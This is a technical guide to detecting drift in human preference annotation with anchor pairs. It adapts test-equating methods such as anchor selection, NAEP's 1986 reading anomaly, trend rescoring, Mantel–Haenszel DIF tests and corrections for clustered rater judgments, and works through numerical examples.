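| Two replies about drinking alcohol while taking a painkiller, one referring the user to a doctor and one explaining the risks | May move towards the direct reply as people get used to AI health advice | Unclear, so the team should not rely on this pair alone |

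Expectations have to allow for chance, because if 100 new raters judge an evenly split pair in each round, the split can easily move by up to 14 points when nothing has changed. It also helps if two or three people write their expectations separately. Pairs they disagree on belong with the unclear ones. *Equating Tests. Part 2* suggests a similar approach to choosing shared test questions, in which several researchers work independently and then compare notes.

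Filling the stable group of anchors with pairs on which the first round's raters agreed produces a false drop in agreement in the next round.

### How many anchors

The usual rules in testing call for about 15 to 30 anchors, based on fairly few studies. Weber and colleagues trace one rule to Coffman, who in 1971 recommended repeating 20 questions or 20% of the test, whichever was more. In 1988 Hills and colleagues combined anchor sets of different sizes with 45 unshared questions, and found that 10 to 30 anchors worked well but five did not. Yang and Houang (1996) got similar results with 12, 20 and 30 anchors in a 60-question test. Ngerano gives the current rule as 20% of the test or at least 15 questions, and *Equating Tests. Part 2* recommends more than 30, citing only its authors' experience.

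The percentages make little sense for annotation. They suit a test of about 50 questions that every candidate answers in full, but a labelling round may have 5,000 target pairs, and 20% of those would be 1,000 anchors.

A better guide is how much individual anchors wander. Even when nothing general has changed, some anchors move up a little between rounds and others move down. If their shifts have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ anchors has a standard error of

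$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a worked example in *Equating Tests. Part 2*, two mathematics tests share 28 questions, after the removal of one outlier. The standard error of the link is 0.073 logits, which means that $s$ is about 0.39. For an 80% chance of detecting a general shift of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

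anchors. With the same amount of wandering, about a dozen anchors would detect a shift of a third of a logit, which is what the made-up project saw between spring and autumn. A fifth of a logit would take 30 anchors, and a tenth would take about 120. The project's 40 anchors could detect about 0.17 logits, or roughly four percentage points on an evenly split pair. Preference pairs may wander more or less than mathematics questions, so each team should estimate its own $s$ after its second round.

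Weber and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of test length, anchor share, sample size and guessing rate, 1,000 times each. The tests had 20 to 80 questions, of which 5% to 25% were anchors, so each test had between one and 20 anchors. The average absolute error in people's estimated abilities was 13.1 when 5% of the questions were anchors, 3.6 at 10%, 1.7 at 20% and 2.1 at 25%. Most of these errors are very large, given that true abilities had a standard deviation of around 1. Very small samples, some of only 25 people, inflated the averages. Still, nearly all the improvement came from the first few anchors.

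The average error also fell as samples grew, from 1.5 with 100 people to 0.4 with 500, and larger samples needed fewer anchors. This result is less encouraging for annotation because every simulated anchor kept its true difficulty. The difficulty of real anchors can change between rounds, and adding raters doesn't prevent that. A project that expects such changes should use more anchors, even if that means collecting fewer judgments on each.

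Topics can also vary by different amounts. Ngerano describes a proposal by Fitzpatrick (2008) to take more anchors from the areas that vary most, a technique borrowed from survey sampling. If half the target items are about cooking and half about medicine, and medical anchors vary twice as much, 40 anchors would divide into about 13 on cooking and 27 on medicine.

### How evenly split they should be

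Pairs that almost everyone judges the same way reveal little about changes in how raters judge. If raters' leaning towards caution drops by a third of a logit, an evenly split pair moves from 50% to 42%, while a pair on which 95% chose the cautious answer moves only to 93%. Research on testing is consistent with this. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, anchors that separated people more sharply gave better estimates of ability, and Ngerano reports that Sinharay and Holland got better results from anchors of medium difficulty than from a miniature version of the whole test.

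However, a set of only evenly split anchor pairs won't show an increase in carelessness, because carelessness pulls splits towards 50–50 and these pairs are already there. Lopsided pairs do move, but the set needs some that favour the cautious answer and some that favour the alternative. Suppose the noise doubles and all of a team's anchors started with 80% choosing the cautious answer. They would fall to 67%, and the team would probably conclude that people had turned against caution. Anchors that started at 20% would rise to 33%, which would show the team that this conclusion was wrong.

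The 2026 audit of AI benchmarks by Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measures how many anchors it takes to detect a stretch of this kind. When researchers replace a benchmark with a new version, the AI systems tested on both versions can act as anchors. Costa relates the two sets of scores by

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

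where $g$ converts the scores to a suitable scale such as log-odds, $\alpha$ is a constant shift and $\varepsilon$ is random error. A slope $\beta$ of 1 means that the new version only shifted the scores, and any other slope means that it also stretched or squeezed them.

Costa had few anchors. Seven systems had taken both versions of the evaluator METR's test of how long a task AI systems can complete, and the slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Six had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its successor MMLU-Pro, and the slope in log-odds was 0.98 (0.79 to 1.16). With so few systems, a slope had to differ from 1 by about 25% for either comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems for the METR test and 23 for MMLU.

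These figures are for the slope, not for a constant shift, and they assume that additional anchors would be as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. Spread matters a great deal here, since the standard error of a slope is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_x\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' old scores. Doubling the spread helps as much as quadrupling the number, so with anchors spread twice as widely, about ten systems would do the work of 31. Costa accordingly recommends choosing anchors from across the whole range of earlier scores.

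For preference pairs, a reasonable compromise is to have most anchors split between 30–70 and 70–30, and a smaller number near 15–85 and 85–15. About half should lean each way.

### The same question in a different place

A repeated item can become harder when it appears later in a test, even if its text stays the same. *Equating Tests. Part 2* gives an example from the PISA tests of 2003, which divided each test booklet into four sections. Every question appeared in four booklets, once in each section, and pupils got their booklets at random. Among pupils who saw a mathematics question called Bricks in the first section, 43.9% answered it correctly, compared with 30.1% of those who saw it in the last. Across the five questions in the example, the percentage of correct answers fell by an average of 11 points between the first section and the last, presumably because the pupils were tired.

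The fall for Bricks is 0.60 in log-odds. The tutorial equates half a logit with roughly a year of growth in primary school, so a testing programme that moved Bricks from the front of the booklet to the back could easily report that pupils had lost a year of learning. The fall is also larger than the change in the made-up project's raters between spring and autumn, which was a third of a logit.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

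NAEP's 1986 results showed how much such changes can matter. Reading scores had dropped sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quotes NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". But scores for 13-year-olds and in the other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar declines.

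NAEP postponed its report on reading trends and looked for a mistake. Its staff considered the statistical procedures, the sampling, the kinds of questions, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day when pupils were taking the test. Lapointe called all of these blind alleys. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not changes in how NAEP ran the assessment. They could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data, because NAEP had changed several things at once and had kept no group of pupils on the old version for comparison.

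The government's panel of experts identified some of the changes, Rothman reported that June. The 1986 test had taken place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one, and pupils had to answer more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. It also suggested that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. Stricter graduation rules introduced in 1983 may have led more pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed in school.

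In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to a sample of pupils, to link the two. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, used the comparison to look for the cause of the 1986 anomaly in reading results. Rothman (1990) summarised their findings in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. They blamed the changed context of the repeated questions and found that reading was back at its 1984 level in 1988, though the report described the results as "not fully understood". A quick recovery fits a problem with the test better than it fits a lasting change in how schools taught reading, the explanation the panel's dissenting member preferred.

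The researchers also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. An annotation project could do the same with new anchors, since it takes at least two rounds to see how much an item drifts.

NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008), a page of its technical documentation, treats the anomaly as proof that changes in context and time pressure can hide small real changes in performance. NAEP now keeps questions together in fixed blocks and measures trends with identical forms, timings and conditions. In every trend assessment from 1988 to 1999, pupils took the 1984 reading booklets. NAEP tested each age group in the same season each time, and it played the mathematics and science questions from a tape so that every pupil worked at the same pace.

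Even so, NAEP warns that conditions can change. Federal law on testing pupils with disabilities and those still learning English changed during the 1990s. NAEP kept its own criteria for excluding pupils, but schools may have excluded different numbers, so NAEP publishes the exclusion rates alongside the results. An annotation project could likewise report how many raters it rejected and how many dropped out.

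### Placing anchors in an annotation round

Raters should not be able to tell which items are anchors. People who know they are being checked tend to take more care, so their anchor ratings would not reflect the fatigue or haste that affects the target items. Anchors should have the same layout as other items, with no special label, and should appear during ordinary work, not in a separate test at the start. Answers that mention a date or an old product need replacing before the first round. Data pipelines often remove duplicates, so someone has to make sure they don't delete the anchors.

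Neighbouring items are harder to control. If a team scatters single anchors among the targets, each anchor has different neighbours every round, and in later rounds those neighbours will be answers from newer and probably better models. Keeping the anchors in one block, as NAEP does, preserves their neighbours, but returning raters can spot a long familiar block more easily. Short runs of about five anchors, always in the same order, are a sensible compromise because every anchor except the first in a run follows the same item each round.

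Runs of anchors can appear at random points in each rater's session, so that tiredness affects them about as much as the targets. This only works if sessions stay the same length across rounds. If spring raters judge 100 pairs per session and autumn raters judge 200, the average anchor comes 50 pairs later in autumn, and a change due to fatigue may look like drift. Recording the position of every item lets the team check for this.

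Timing includes the season, the deadline and the pay, since pay affects how fast people work. A project that runs one round in a quiet month and the next before the holidays risks the same trouble the Setswana team had when its last batches fell at the end of the semester.

Anchors also take up raters' time. In the made-up project every rater judges all 40, which is a lot if a session has only 100 pairs. The team could instead divide the anchors into eight runs of five and give each rater four runs at random. Each rater would then judge 20 anchors, and 100 raters would produce about 50 judgments per anchor. Any two runs would share about 21 raters, which is enough to connect them in the analysis. The team must assign the runs at random and in the same way every round. If a supervisor gave the anchors to the most reliable raters in spring and to whoever was free in autumn, the anchors would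 seem to drift for that reason alone.

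## Testing whether judgments of the anchors have moved

Anchor judgments always change a little between rounds, because people do not judge the same thing the same way every time. Before a team describes a change as drift, it needs to know how much change to expect when the raters, the instructions and people's values stay the same. The best evidence comes from studies in which people judged the same items twice.

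### How often people contradict themselves

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies the spread of the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. Two of the researchers each labelled the same 1,000 excerpts, mostly as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers they came from. To check their consistency, the labelling page showed each of them 40 early excerpts from each of two batches a second time, under new identifiers and mixed in with new excerpts. One researcher gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label and the other gave 67, so about one label in five changed within a batch.

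Preferences between AI answers can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 51 (68%). They made the same choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a reply "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

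A rate of 68% looks close to coin-tossing, yet it is compatible with a fairly clear preference. If a person picks their favourite with probability $p$ each time, two choices match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So the result is what we would expect if every participant had a favourite in every pair and picked it four times out of five.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They also rated pairs of identical answers as a check and gave the maximum in 46 of 48 ratings, so carelessness is probably not the main reason the other ratings changed.

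The longest gap between ratings was six months, in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). A representative of a disability organisation rated AI-generated images of the community from 1 to 5, then rated some of them again. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level difference counts four times as much as a one-level difference. Most changes were by a single level, and the overall spread of ratings stayed much the same. The researchers examined cases where the ratings differed and concluded that the rater had become more or less sensitive to certain errors, but with only one rater it is hard to distinguish this from noise.

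### Raters who learn on the job

Returning raters can also change in a consistent direction. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled AI-written texts in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each labelled 30 texts in the first week, another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), who released the data in *IMPACTeen*, note that the annotators could no longer see their first labels.

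The psychologists and communication experts in the group listed an average of 2.28 possible consequences per text the first time and 3.27 the second. The teenagers, parents and teachers barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. People also worked faster, at 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6. But annotators' agreement on which techniques of influence a text contained hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) went from 0.319 to 0.327. A team that tracked only this agreement would have missed that the experts were listing more consequences.

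Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence. That is plausible, although the question-and-answer session they held after the first 30 texts may have contributed. Either way, the same people judged the same texts differently within about a month, and there is no reason to think their values had changed. A project that brings back its spring raters in autumn could see similar changes on its anchors, especially if the raters are specialists.

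### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion in their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used two public datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

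The PluriHarms figure overstates the noise because it comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other. Up to 100 people scored each pair. In the three pairs whose prompts mean the same thing, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave a chatbot's one-line greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases don't show how often people score identical exchanges inconsistently, because the researchers took them only from pairs they had already found to be inconsistent.

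The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected a preference the person had put together on the spot from whatever stood out, four reflected confusion about the task, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. They draw on survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers to the same political question months apart. They conclude that developers should check whether labels are preferences before asking how to combine them.

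Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the objection that inattentive raters cause most of this inconsistency and that a better statistical model of noise would absorb it. They report that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. It also isn't symmetric, since the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Part of that gap may arise because random answers average near the middle of the scale, which is lower than other raters' scores if most of the prompts are harmful. Even so, a round with more erratic raters would look more lenient although nobody's standards had changed.

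For anchors, however, some inconsistency is tolerable. A test for drift compares the share of raters who choose an answer in each round, so a rater who picks the cautious answer three times out of four still contributes information, as long as raters are about as inconsistent in both rounds. Pairs on which raters have no opinion are a real problem, because the split stays near 50–50 even if raters' leanings change. In a single round, these pairs look the same as pairs on which raters have firm preferences but are evenly divided. Asking a few pilot raters to judge each candidate anchor twice would distinguish the two kinds of pair.

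### Noise goes both ways

If labels change only because of noise, about as many should change in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test counts the changes in each direction and calculates how often tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

In the study of "rather than", one researcher changed three repeats to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which gives a p-value of 1. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which gives 0.5. Neither result suggests drift, but the test had little chance of finding any. Seven changes would have been significant at the 5% level only if all of them had gone in the same direction, and two changes could not have been significant at all.

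The second researcher's labels may have drifted. Among excerpts from 2026 papers, they marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The hidden repeats can't show whether drift caused the rise, because each excerpt was repeated only within its own batch. Repeating 40 excerpts from the first batch in the second would have been a better check for the same amount of work.

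McNemar's test needs the same person to judge an item twice. Most annotation projects hire different raters each round and so have to compare groups of raters.

### Rescoring old answers

Examination boards have the same problem with essays and other written answers that people must score. When a question is reused, this year's scorers may be stricter than last year's. To check, boards have this year's scorers rescore some of last year's answers, then compare the new scores with the old ones. This is called trend scoring. The old answers act as anchors because their text is fixed.

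A board may not want a plain random sample of the old answers. If few of them got the top score, the sample would contain hardly any of those, and mistakes in applying the top score would go unnoticed. According to *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), NAEP uses a mixture in which part of the sample matches the original distribution of scores and part contains equal numbers from each score. This helps find errors, but it makes the usual comparison of old and new scores misleading.

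Donoghue and Sgammato show this with three small tables. In each, a board rescores 100 old answers on a scale of 1 to 2, and the new scorers give half the answers a 1 and half a 2, whatever the original score was.

| Sample | Original score | New score 1 | New score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal numbers | 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Mostly 2s | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
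| Mostly 2s | 2 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Mostly 1s | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Mostly 1s | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

(The published tables label the rows as the new scores, but the scorers behave identically in all three only if the rows are the original scores, as here.)

With equal numbers of 1s and 2s, the average is 1.5 both times and nothing seems to have changed. In the sample with mostly 2s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, so the new scorers look strict, and a paired t-test gives |t| = 6.83. In the sample with mostly 1s, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, so the same scorers look lenient, with |t| = 4.66. Either value would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a change. But the new average is 1.5 in every sample, and the old average depends only on which answers the board picked.

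The problem also occurs with competent scorers. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example in which 80% of answers originally scored 1 and the rest 0. On rescoring, an answer that had a 1 gets a 1 again in 90% of cases, and an answer that had a 0 gets a 1 in 40% of cases. These rates are the same within the first year and between years, so there is no drift.

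| Sample with an original score of 1 | New score of 1 | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| 80%, as in the full set | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |

Cohen's kappa still depends on the mix of scores in the sample, even though it corrects for chance agreement using how often each group of scorers gives each score. As the share of 1s in the sample grows, exact agreement rises and kappa falls, so a team could report better or worse consistency by choosing its statistic. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already shown that sampling distorts exact agreement and t-tests. They found that reweighting the sample to match the original mix corrects the expected values but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests work.

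### Comparing like with like

The solution is to compare the new scores with a second set of scores from the first round. This requires that two people independently scored some of the answers in that round. For all the answers that originally got a particular score, the analyst compares the first round's second scores with the new ones. If the scoring has not changed, the two should match on average for each original score, however the board sampled the answers. Donoghue and Sgammato call this conditional analysis.

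To get a single result, the analyst weights the differences by how common each original score was:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{x}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the average second score in the first round for answers that originally got score $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is their average score in the new round, $w_k$ is the share of answers with that original score, and $s_k$ is the standard error of the difference. If nothing has changed, $E$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 or below about −2 suggest drift.

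Suppose raters on a project accept or reject AI answers, and in spring they accept 80%. A second spring rater judges 200 of the accepted answers and 200 of the rejected ones, and accepts 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. In autumn, new raters judge 200 answers from each group and accept 84% of the previously accepted answers and 31% of the previously rejected ones.

The autumn raters are stricter than the second spring raters, although a simple comparison gives the opposite result. Half of the autumn sample had been accepted in spring, and the autumn raters accept 57.5% of the sample, an apparent rise of 7.5 percentage points with a t of 3.1. But the autumn raters accept fewer answers than the second spring raters did both among those accepted in spring and among those rejected, by six points in one group and nine in the other. Weighted by the spring mix, the drop is 6.6 points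 and $E$ is −2.3.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method in 78,750 simulated conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. When scoring had not changed, paired tests raised far too many false alarms unless the sample matched the original distribution of scores. The weighted conditional test had a false alarm rate of about 2% under all three sampling plans, below the usual 5%. When scoring had changed, it detected the change in 79% of runs on average. A version that used only the order of the scores did almost as well.

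The detection rate is less reassuring than it looks. The smallest simulated change in strictness was half a unit on the ability scale, which moves the log-odds by 0.85 for an item of typical discrimination. This shift is more than twice the change of a third of a logit in the made-up project with spring and autumn rounds. The average also includes conditions in which only the scorers' ability to tell good answers from bad had changed, and the test detected those changes much less often.

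Projects that choose their anchors before the first round and have every rater judge all of them avoid most of this trouble and can compare the spring and autumn shares directly. The conditional test is for projects that pick anchors from old data based on the labels those items received.

### Anchors chosen for their agreement

Picking anchors because raters agreed on them creates a similar illusion, even when many people judged each pair. Suppose that in each of many pairs, 75% of all potential raters prefer the cautious answer. A team shows every pair to 20 people and keeps the pairs on which at least 17 agree, hoping to use them as stable anchors.

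About 23% of the pairs pass. The real share is 75% for every pair, so the ones that pass do so because their 20 raters happened to agree more than usual. The kept pairs averaged 87.6% agreement. When new raters judge them in autumn, agreement returns to about 75%, a fall of nearly 13 points with no drift. Even a pair that only just qualified, with 17 of 20, should fall by ten points. The team would probably conclude that the autumn raters were careless, because the splits have moved towards 50–50.

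Selection can also create a false increase. If the team wants evenly split anchors and keeps pairs on which six to 14 of the 20 chose the cautious answer, about 38% of these same pairs would pass. The average share choosing the cautious answer would be 65% at selection and would then rise to 75%, which looks like a growing preference for caution.

The remedy is to have one group of people choose the anchors and a different group provide the baseline. In the example, the 20 pilot raters would choose the anchors, and the team would discard their labels. The 100 spring raters would then judge the chosen pairs, and the team would compare their answers with those of the autumn raters. This takes a little more labelling. Without it, the size of the false drift depends on the number of pilot raters and the cut-off, and it can easily exceed any real drift.

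### Why 4,000 judgments are fewer than they look

Anchors with an agreed key need no double scoring, because judgments are compared with a fixed correct answer. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research that used this approach on an American school examination from 2016 to 2018. The researchers used answers that experts had already scored to measure how strict the scorers were each year. Scoring was stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short English answers, while on essays some aspects became stricter and others more lenient. The combined effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Drift can therefore be real but too small to matter, although annotation projects may train and monitor their raters less closely than examination boards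 do.

In an annotation project, suppose that 100 raters each judge 40 keyed anchors in spring and 100 others do so in autumn. Agreement with the key falls from 82% to 79%. Each round has 4,000 judgments, and the standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.82 - 0.79}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.805 \times 0.195 / 4000}} \approx 3.4$$

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the drift looks certain.

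But this calculation treats the 4,000 judgments as if they came from 4,000 people. A careful rater agrees with the key on most items and a careless one on fewer, so judgments by the same person resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if raters are interchangeable and 1 if each rater is always right or always wrong. With $m$ judgments per rater, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of

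$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 40 judgments per rater and $\rho$ at 0.08, the factor is 4.12. This correlation is modest, corresponding to a standard deviation of about 11 points in raters' underlying agreement rates. Yet it makes the 4,000 judgments equivalent to only 971 independent ones and lowers $z$ from 3.4 to 1.7. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

The simplest correct method is to calculate each rater's agreement rate and compare the 100 spring rates with the 100 autumn rates in an ordinary t-test. The same test works for preference anchors, with each rater's share of cautious choices in place of the agreement rate. If the same people return in autumn, the analyst can subtract each person's spring rate from their autumn rate, which removes stable differences between raters. In the example, this would raise $z$ to about 3.5 if each person's level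 of care had stayed the same apart from the general fall. The result would then apply to those 100 people and would include the effect of anything they had learned on the job.

More anchors per rater would help very little. If everyone judged 80 keyed anchors instead of 40, $z$ would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8. Having 200 raters judge 40 each would take the same number of judgments and raise $z$ to 2.4.

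Preference anchors probably have a higher correlation than keyed ones, because people differ more in taste than in arithmetic. In the hypothetical project, if raters' leanings towards caution have a standard deviation of one logit, $\rho$ is about 0.17. A fall from 60% to 52% on the anchors then gives a $z$ of 7.2 if the analyst ignores the correlation and 2.6 if the analyst accounts for it. The drift is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker.

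This also changes the earlier estimate that 40 anchors could detect a shift of 0.17 logits, which allowed only for random movement in the anchors. The choice of raters adds a standard error of about 0.12 logits, twice as much as the anchors. The two sources together raise the smallest shift the project could reliably detect to about 0.4 logits, or nearly ten percentage points on an evenly split pair. A real shift of a third of a logit would reach significance only about two times in three.

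With the same number of judgments, the project could lower the smallest detectable shift to roughly 0.26 logits by hiring 400 raters each round and giving each of them ten anchors at random. However, 400 raters cost more to recruit and train than 100. With only ten anchors per rater, the team would also learn less about which individual anchors have moved if the anchors are not all judged equally often.

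## Finding which anchors have moved

An average over 40 anchors doesn't show which ones have moved. If the share of cautious choices in the made-up project falls from 60% in spring to 52% in autumn, every anchor may have fallen by about eight points, or a dozen may have fallen by more than 25 points each while the rest stayed where they were. A uniform fall suggests a different pool of raters or a general change of mood, while a steep fall on a dozen anchors suggests that something about those pairs has changed.

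To tell these patterns apart, analysts test each anchor for DIF by comparing spring and autumn raters who lean equally towards caution.

### Comparing raters who are alike

Raw shares are a poor guide to whether an anchor has moved, because they also change when the mix of raters changes. For example, suppose that in both spring and autumn, raters who seldom favour caution pick an anchor's cautious answer 40% of the time, and raters who often favour it do so 70% of the time. If spring had 30 less cautious raters and 70 more cautious ones, and autumn had 60 and 40, the share of cautious choices would fall from 61% to 52%, even though the anchor works exactly as before. Psychometricians call this kind of gap "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish it from DIF, which appears only when analysts "compare the comparable".

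Matching pupils by score can change whether a question is flagged. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) compared two years of an American state's arts test for fourth-graders. On one repeated question, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 49%, and it was an outlier on a simple plot of difficulties. But the pupils who took that version of the test in the second year did worse on its repeated questions overall, averaging 4.2 points out of 9, down from 4.6. Among pupils with the same score, the question no longer stood out.

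For annotation, the natural way to match raters is by how often they chose the cautious answer in the other anchors. Target pairs can't be used for this because they differ between rounds. The analyst sorts raters into bands with similar counts of cautious choices and compares spring with autumn within each band.

The count usually works better if it includes the anchor under test. Suppose the spring raters are more cautious on average. If a spring rater and an autumn rater have the same count on the other anchors, the spring rater is still probably a little more cautious, because the count is a noisy measure. The spring rater would therefore choose the cautious answer slightly more often, even on an anchor that hasn't moved. Under the Rasch model, the full count removes this bias because it contains all the information in the choices about how cautious a rater is. The difference is small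 with 40 anchors but matters with five or six.

All the anchors in the count should measure the same thing. Whether a rater spots a wrong percentage doesn't measure how cautious they are, so anchors with an agreed correct answer need a separate analysis.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their test in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986) proposed it for exam questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. The test combines the comparisons from all the bands into one odds ratio. Here is one anchor from the made-up project, with each round's 100 raters split into two bands of 50.

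| Band | Round | Chose the cautious answer | Chose the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low count of cautious choices | Spring | 30 | 20 |
| Low count of cautious choices | Autumn | 20 | 30 |
| High count of cautious choices | Spring | 40 | 10 |
| High count of cautious choices | Autumn | 32 | 18 |

In band $j$, let $A_j$ and $B_j$ be the numbers of spring raters who chose the cautious and the direct answer, $C_j$ and $D_j$ the same numbers for autumn, and $T_j$ the total. The common odds ratio is

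$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_j A_jD_j/T_j}{\sum_j B_jC_j/T_j} = \frac{30\times30/100 + 40\times18/100}{20\times20/100 + 10\times32/100} = \frac{16.2}{7.2} = 2.25$$

Among comparable raters, the odds of choosing the cautious answer were 2.25 times as high in spring as in autumn. The ratio happens to be the same in each band. A ratio of 1 would mean that the anchor had not moved relative to the others.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts this ratio to its own delta scale by taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The result here is −1.91, and the minus sign means that autumn raters were less inclined to choose the cautious answer. Michaelides gives the usual formula for the variance of the logarithm:

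$$\frac{\sum_j (A_jD_j + \alpha B_jC_j)\,(A_j + D_j + \alpha(B_j + C_j))/T_j^2}{2\left(\sum_j A_jD_j/T_j\right)^2} = \frac{48.96}{524.88} \approx 0.093$$

The square root is 0.305, and multiplying by 2.35 gives a standard error of 0.72 on the delta scale. The 200 judgments of this anchor need no correction for clustering, because each comes from a different person.

ETS sorts items into three categories by the size of delta and its statistical significance, ignoring the sign.

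| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta is not significantly different from 0, or is below 1.0 |
| B, moderate | Delta is significantly different from 0 and at least 1.0, but fails a condition for C |
| C, large | Delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

The anchor's delta is above 1.0 and 2.7 standard errors from zero, which rules out A. It is large enough for C, but it exceeds 1.0 by only 0.91, or 1.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.6. The anchor is therefore a B. With the same shares and about 170 raters in each round, it would have been a C.

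A B rating does not show that an anchor's movement was moderate. With 100 raters a round, an anchor whose true delta is −1.9 would land in category C only about one time in three. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. Part of the reason is that an item whose true delta is exactly 1.5 will come out below 1.5 about half the time, however many people answer it.

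Rated anchors need a different measure because raters have more than two options. The analyst compares the average autumn rating with the average from matched spring raters, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. In the scheme Michaelides uses, a significant difference in either direction counts as moderate above 0.17 and large above 0.25. One arts question, rated from 0 to 4, had a difference of −0.18, just past the threshold for moderate. Michaelides notes that the scoring of that question may have changed rather than the pupils' answers. Rescoring old answers is meant to catch this problem.

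### Raters who move apart

The Mantel–Haenszel test looks for a shift in the same direction across all the bands. It can miss an anchor that has moved one way for some raters and the other way for the rest. Logistic regression can detect both patterns. It models the log-odds of choosing the cautious answer as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 SR$$

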